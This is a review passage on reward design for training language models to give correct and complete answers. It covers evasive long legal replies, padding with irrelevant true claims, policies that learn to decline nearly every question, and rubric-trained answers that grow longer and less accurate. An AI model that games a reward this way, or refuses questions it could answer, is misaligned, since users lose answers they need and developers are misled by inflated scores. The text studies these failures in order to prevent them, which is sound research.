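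Evasive answers can also be long. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length regardless of correctness. The reward involved no human ratings or learned critic. On 320 test questions, the average answer grew from 107 words to 193, the share ending in a clear yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

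The model's apparent avoidance of commitment may instead come from the length limit. The model was told to put its verdict at the end, and the experiment cut off every reply at 256 tokens. The reward rose with reply length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit. In the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens, so many were probably cut off before the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a learned reluctance to answer. Testing the same trained model with a higher limit would do much to settle the question.

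They also offer a mathematical argument that not answering is the best strategy under such a reward. It assumes that a reply can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without a verdict, so dropping the verdict doesn't lower the reward. With the limit in place, the verdict also takes up space that the policy could use for text that raises the reward. The argument holds for any critic that ignores whether a reply gives a verdict, but it doesn't show that dropping the verdict helps when there is room for one.

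After training, the model gave too few verdicts to show whether it could still reason. It was right in 65.7% of about 35 verdicts, compared with 55.6% of its verdicts before training. On a smaller set of test questions, it gave five verdicts and got one right. The researchers also trained the model only once, so another run might give different figures.

Sahoo and Shenk had designed a score to detect the problem by measuring how lawyerly an answer looks. It depended mostly on length, which the reward was already pushing up, and nearly every answer scored close to the maximum after training. A measure of evasiveness shouldn't share features with the reward, and an evaluation shouldn't reuse the judge from training. Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B both to train their models and to score them on FACTS Grounding, so those gains in accuracy may partly reflect errors that the judge misses.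 They scored the other two long-answer tests with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest putting the verdict first, ending the reward for length well below the limit, and deducting at least half a point if the verdict is missing. A reward for correctness would need to be larger to make short answers worthwhile, because under their formula a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about 2 points less than the long replies the model had learned to write.

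## Scoring rules that reward correct and complete answers

If training teaches a model to say less, the developer can change what the score rewards. The main options are to add points for correct content, to give "I don't know" an explicit score, and to grade answers against a written list of criteria. Each can weaken the incentive to leave things out, but each has also produced new faults in training.

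### Paying for correct detail

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a reward with three parts. Software called VeriScore splits an answer into claims, and a language model checks each claim against web search results. If the answer makes T claims and the search results support F of them, the reward is

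F/(T + 1) + w_d·log(1 + F) + w_r·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0)

The reward has three parts, for precision, detail and relevance. The weights w_d and w_r set how much detail and relevance count. The judge is a prompted model, so no human ratings enter the reward directly.

The precision part has its own threshold. Adding a claim raises the expected value of F/(T + 1) only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current value. The threshold is 28/41, or 0.68, for an answer with 28 supported claims out of 40, and 0.93 for one with 38 out of 40. A very accurate policy would therefore score higher on this part by leaving out a dose limit that it gets right nine times in ten. The detail part lowers the threshold. For the answer with 28 supported claims, it falls to 0.67 if w_d is 0.01 and to 0.60 if w_d is 0.1.

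The extra 1 in the denominator also discourages very short answers. An answer with one claim, if supported, scores 0.5, while an answer with 20 claims, all supported, scores 0.95. This may be why training on precision alone didn't shorten the answers in Chen and colleagues' comparison, although they warn that it can. The table gives averages over six tests, with GPT-4o judging which answer was better.

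| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the untrained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (w_d = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (w_r = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (w_d = 0.01, w_r = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
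| All three (w_d = 0.1, w_r = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The policy trained on precision and detail is the best of these if only its claims are judged, but GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The researchers found that the trained policy had padded its answers with true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when a policy was asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

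Chen and colleagues trained their main model with a reward for precision and relevance that gave detail no weight. The trained model made more supported claims than the untrained one and about half as many unsupported claims. However, people did not rate the answers, and nobody checked whether they covered the facts a reader needed.

### A reproduction with a tenth of the training

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained this method and four others. Precision rose about a tenth as much as in the published results, and the number of supported claims fell instead of rising.

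| Test | Precision, published | Precision, reproduced | Supported claims, published | Supported claims, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% | 10.3 to 14.8 | 12.1 to 10.9 |
| General factual requests | 60.2% to 79.7% | 61.9% to 64.7% | 30.7 to 36.9 | 20.0 to 18.1 |

This is weak evidence against the method, because the reproduction ran for only 400 steps, 11% of the original training, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Amatya and colleagues had therefore predicted a gain far below the published one.

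The fall in detail probably didn't come from the reward either. Before reinforcement learning, both teams trained the model to imitate example answers. In the reproduction, the model made 10.3 supported claims per biography after this stage and 10.1 after reinforcement learning with the full reward. In the original study, the same stage cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 29.0. A tester should therefore measure the model after each stage, or a loss of detail from imitation may look like a fault in the reward.

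In the reproduction, 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained padding, meaning claims that were true but didn't address the request. The reward tended to be higher when there were more of these claims. But the untrained model padded too. Discounting irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 percentage points for the untrained model and 4.1 for the retrained model. On the general requests, the retrained model had the larger drop, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The reward allows padding, but this short run doesn't show that the model learned to exploit that.

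Penalising irrelevant claims could bring omissions back, because the judge of relevance sometimes removes relevant claims. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the judge was correct on 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed. VeriScore also erred mostly by rejecting true claims, so a policy trained on its verdicts would lose points for some of them. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected.

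### Rewarding coverage of a list of facts

A more direct remedy is to list the facts an answer should contain and pay for each one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had the untrained model answer each question eight times. They split these answers into claims, checked them against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones, minus duplicates and trivia, as a checklist. During training, a language model marks each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two of the rewards are then

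recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

The recall reward is the same whether a policy gets an item wrong or leaves it out, so a guess can raise the reward but can't lower it. A policy with six items right and none wrong already has the maximum precision reward, so attempting a seventh can only lower that reward or leave it unchanged. If the list has ten items and the two rewards have equal weight, attempting the seventh raises the expected combined reward when the policy is more than 59% likely to get it right.

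The checklist can't catch false claims about things it doesn't cover. Li and colleagues therefore trained another critic on the verified claims to estimate whether each claim in an answer is true, and they reward answers according to the average estimate. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model. Recall and precision come from LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia. Recall is the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. The preference figures come from another test, LongFact.

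| Factual reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision sharply but cut recall by almost half, which is the fault that rewards for correct and complete answers are meant to prevent. Adding the checklist restored recall and kept part of the gain in precision. This is the clearest evidence here that rewarding coverage can counter the pressure to leave things out.

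However, the checklist contains only facts that the untrained model gave in at least one of its eight answers. If none of those answers mentioned the dose limit for paracetamol, the model would not be penalised for leaving it out. Li and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to train the model to state facts it could already produce, not to teach it new ones. A developer who needs the dose limit in the answer has to add it to the checklist from a source or an expert's list, as in the method of listing facts and then checking each one.

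### A separate critic for completeness

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes an early version of this idea that uses critics trained on human feedback. Annotators marked faults in answers to questions that came with source passages. The researchers used these marks to train three reward models, which scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, the accuracy of each sentence and the completeness of the whole answer. The completeness model learned from pairs of answers in which one left out less than the other.

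They then trained policies with all three reward models and with each one removed in turn. The scores below come from the reward models themselves.

| Training | Average length | Completeness score | Sentences with no factual error found | Parts of sentences with no relevance fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97 | 0.07 | 73.5% | 51.4% |
| All three reward models | 102 | 0.27 | 82.5% | 51.6% |
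| Without completeness | 94 | 0.12 | 79.9% | 56.5% |
| Without relevance | 179 | 0.74 | 77.1% | 24.9% |
| Without accuracy | 78 | −0.18 | 64.0% | 71.6% |

Without the completeness model, the answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information. Removing the relevance model led the policy to copy long stretches of the source passages, which gave it by far the highest completeness score but buried the answer in other material.

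The relevance model could also cause omissions. When the researchers doubled its weight from 0.2 to 0.4, the average length fell from 110 to 75 and the completeness score from 0.24 to −0.23. Many of its mistakes concerned background information, which it sometimes marked as irrelevant when annotators had not.

The study also trained a policy on people's overall preferences between answers. Its completeness score rose from −0.05 to 0.10, so in this experiment human preferences didn't teach the policy to leave things out, though the annotators had the source passages in front of them. The policy trained on all three models scored slightly higher, at 0.14. People who compared the two policies' answers found the three-model policy's answer more complete 19.5% of the time, less complete 9.5% of the time and about the same otherwise. The separate completeness model therefore seems to help only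 a little.

### Putting a price on "I don't know"

For questions with one short answer, a developer can directly set how declining to answer is scored relative to right and wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems with its scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model got about 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25%, while right answers fell only to 87.6%. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right.

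The harsher penalty is worth using only if errors really are that harmful. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses ten, the model trained with λ = 10 scores 35 points per 100 problems and the one trained with λ = 1 scores 25. If a wrong answer loses only one point, they score 60 and 81 respectively.

The researchers also tried to recover lost answers by passing each declined problem to a model trained with a smaller penalty. Starting with the λ = 10 model and ending with the λ = 1 model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone.

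In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point and varied the reward r for "I don't know". Answering then gives a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, Granite and Qwen, on multiple-choice medical questions.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite: right, wrong, declined | Qwen: right, wrong, declined |
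|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

At a reward of 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, while Qwen still answered most of the questions. Before training, when both models could decline, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it tried, below the required 65%, while Qwen was right on 71%. The test had only about 100 questions, so Qwen's 41% could easily be 10 points too high or too low, but this doesn't change the contrast with Granite.

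### When a policy stops answering

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) explains how this collapse happens. The paper studies a training method in which the policy answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the replies that score above the group's average. If attempts score less on average than "I don't know", the groups that contain both push the policy towards declining. Attempts become rarer, so the policy has fewer chances to learn to answer correctly. Once the attempts have disappeared, more training won't bring them back.

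With the reward of 1, 0 and −λ, a model may learn to stop answering when λ is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is its accuracy before training. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a small model that answered 70.1% of school maths problems correctly, which puts the limit at about 2.3. With λ = 9, the model stopped answering in both runs. With λ = 3, slightly above the limit, it kept answering, probably because its accuracy improved before it could learn to stop. The limit is therefore a safe starting point for choosing λ, but exceeding it slightly doesn't always stop the model from answering.

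They suggest starting with a milder setting and making it harsher once the policy has improved. In their experiments on logic problems, models trained in this order kept giving honest answers at a setting where models trained harshly from the start mostly began to bluff. They didn't test this schedule on "I don't know" answers, but the same reasoning applies.

A policy that seems to be collapsing may still recover. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained on logic puzzles with λ = 10 declined 97% of the easy ones after 80 steps. By step 300, it declined 10% of the easy ones and still more than 95% of the hard ones.

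Other training choices also affect how often a model declines to answer. Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, declining scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. In four of their runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. A fifth run, which began with example answers and used smaller training steps, declined only 0.2%, even though its low average reward suggests that declining would often have scored better.

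A reward can't reinforce a reply that the model never gives. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on maths problems with a reward of −0.25 for declining, it never learned to decline, because it had almost never done so before training. For a second version, they began by training the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this version got 26% of the problems wrong instead of 34%, but its right answers fell from 66% to 35%. The reward for declining probably doesn't explain that fall, because it was lower for the second version (−0.5), which should have encouraged the model to answer.

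When accuracy leaves out declined questions, it can rise even as a model gives fewer correct answers. Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 hard factual questions, and its accuracy by this measure rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as its developers had claimed. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

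### Scoring against a rubric

Advice often has no single correct answer to check, so developers turn to rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a common way to turn one into a score. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should have and negative for something it should avoid. The score is

(weights of desired things present + weights of undesired things absent, ignoring minus signs) / total of all weights, ignoring minus signs

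A rubric can penalise an answer for leaving out a dose limit, but it is much easier for a rubric writer to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer could go wrong. In a sample of 500 medical and scientific rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check whether something is present, and only 8.6% to criteria that check whether something is accurate or absent.

Training shifted answers toward the criteria that carried the most weight. In a medical run with a strong prompted judge, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As answers grew longer, they also contained more incorrect claims. Three leading AI models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they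 graded without it. They rated the trained policy about one point higher out of seven for completeness, but lower for accuracy and relevance, and almost three points lower for conciseness.

A single criterion against false claims wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for listed facts and 1 point for containing nothing false. An answer with every fact and one invented claim scores 90%, and further false claims don't lower the score. A short, accurate answer that covers 5 points' worth of facts scores 60%. Subtracting points for each false claim would make every one lower the score, though the study didn't test this. Rubrics can also bring back needless caveats, because stock wording satisfies a criterion that asks for a disclaimer.

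A judge can miss omissions even when it uses a rubric. The researchers examined criteria that the training judge had credited and all three leading models had rejected. In about 35% of these cases, the judge had credited something the answer didn't state, for example by inferring a claim from context or accepting a main point without its required qualification. A judge that does this could pass "Yes, paracetamol is safe with warfarin" on a criterion that requires the safe dose.

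A stronger judge reduces the problem. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. However, the run where answers became longer and less accurate also used the stronger judge, so better judging doesn't make up for an unbalanced rubric.

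### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends mainly on whether someone can say in advance what a complete answer contains.

| Task | What to reward | Check before training | What must hold together afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | Correct answers, with 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error | Is λ below p/(1 − p), and does the policy ever decline? | Fewer wrong answers, and few or no correct answers lost, as shares of all questions |
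| Long answers with a source | Coverage of a list of facts from the source, accuracy of every claim, and relevance | Does the list include facts the policy never mentions? | More required facts, fewer false claims, and no more irrelevant material |
| Open-ended advice | A rubric of essential facts, with a deduction for each false claim | How much of the weight penalises faults, and can the judge spot a missing qualification? | More essential facts, fewer false claims, and readers who prefer the new answers without seeing the rubric |

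For short answers, the penalty λ should reflect how much harm an error does in use. If a policy is right 60% of the time, λ can safely start no higher than 1.5. A developer who wants the policy to answer only when it is at least 90% sure needs λ = 9. They should start near 1 and raise λ as accuracy improves. If accuracy stops improving well below 90%, a penalty of 9 may teach the policy to decline every question.

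For long answers based on a source, the list of required facts should come from that source, not from the policy's own attempts. The developer can then adjust the scoring weights so that stating a required fact scores better than omitting it once the policy is as confident as the subject requires. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the number of claims is a poor substitute.

For advice, someone who knows the subject should mark which facts are essential, so that the policy can't make up for a missing dose limit by adding several minor points. The comparison without the rubric should happen during training as well as at the end, and training should stop if readers begin to prefer earlier answers.

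In all three cases, the tester should use a judge that wasn't used in training and count correct and false claims separately. Refusals and needless hedges or caveats shouldn't increase on questions that the policy could already answer correctly. If hedges increase, the developer should separately correct how the critic scores them, for example by removing the hedge direction from the critic's activations.
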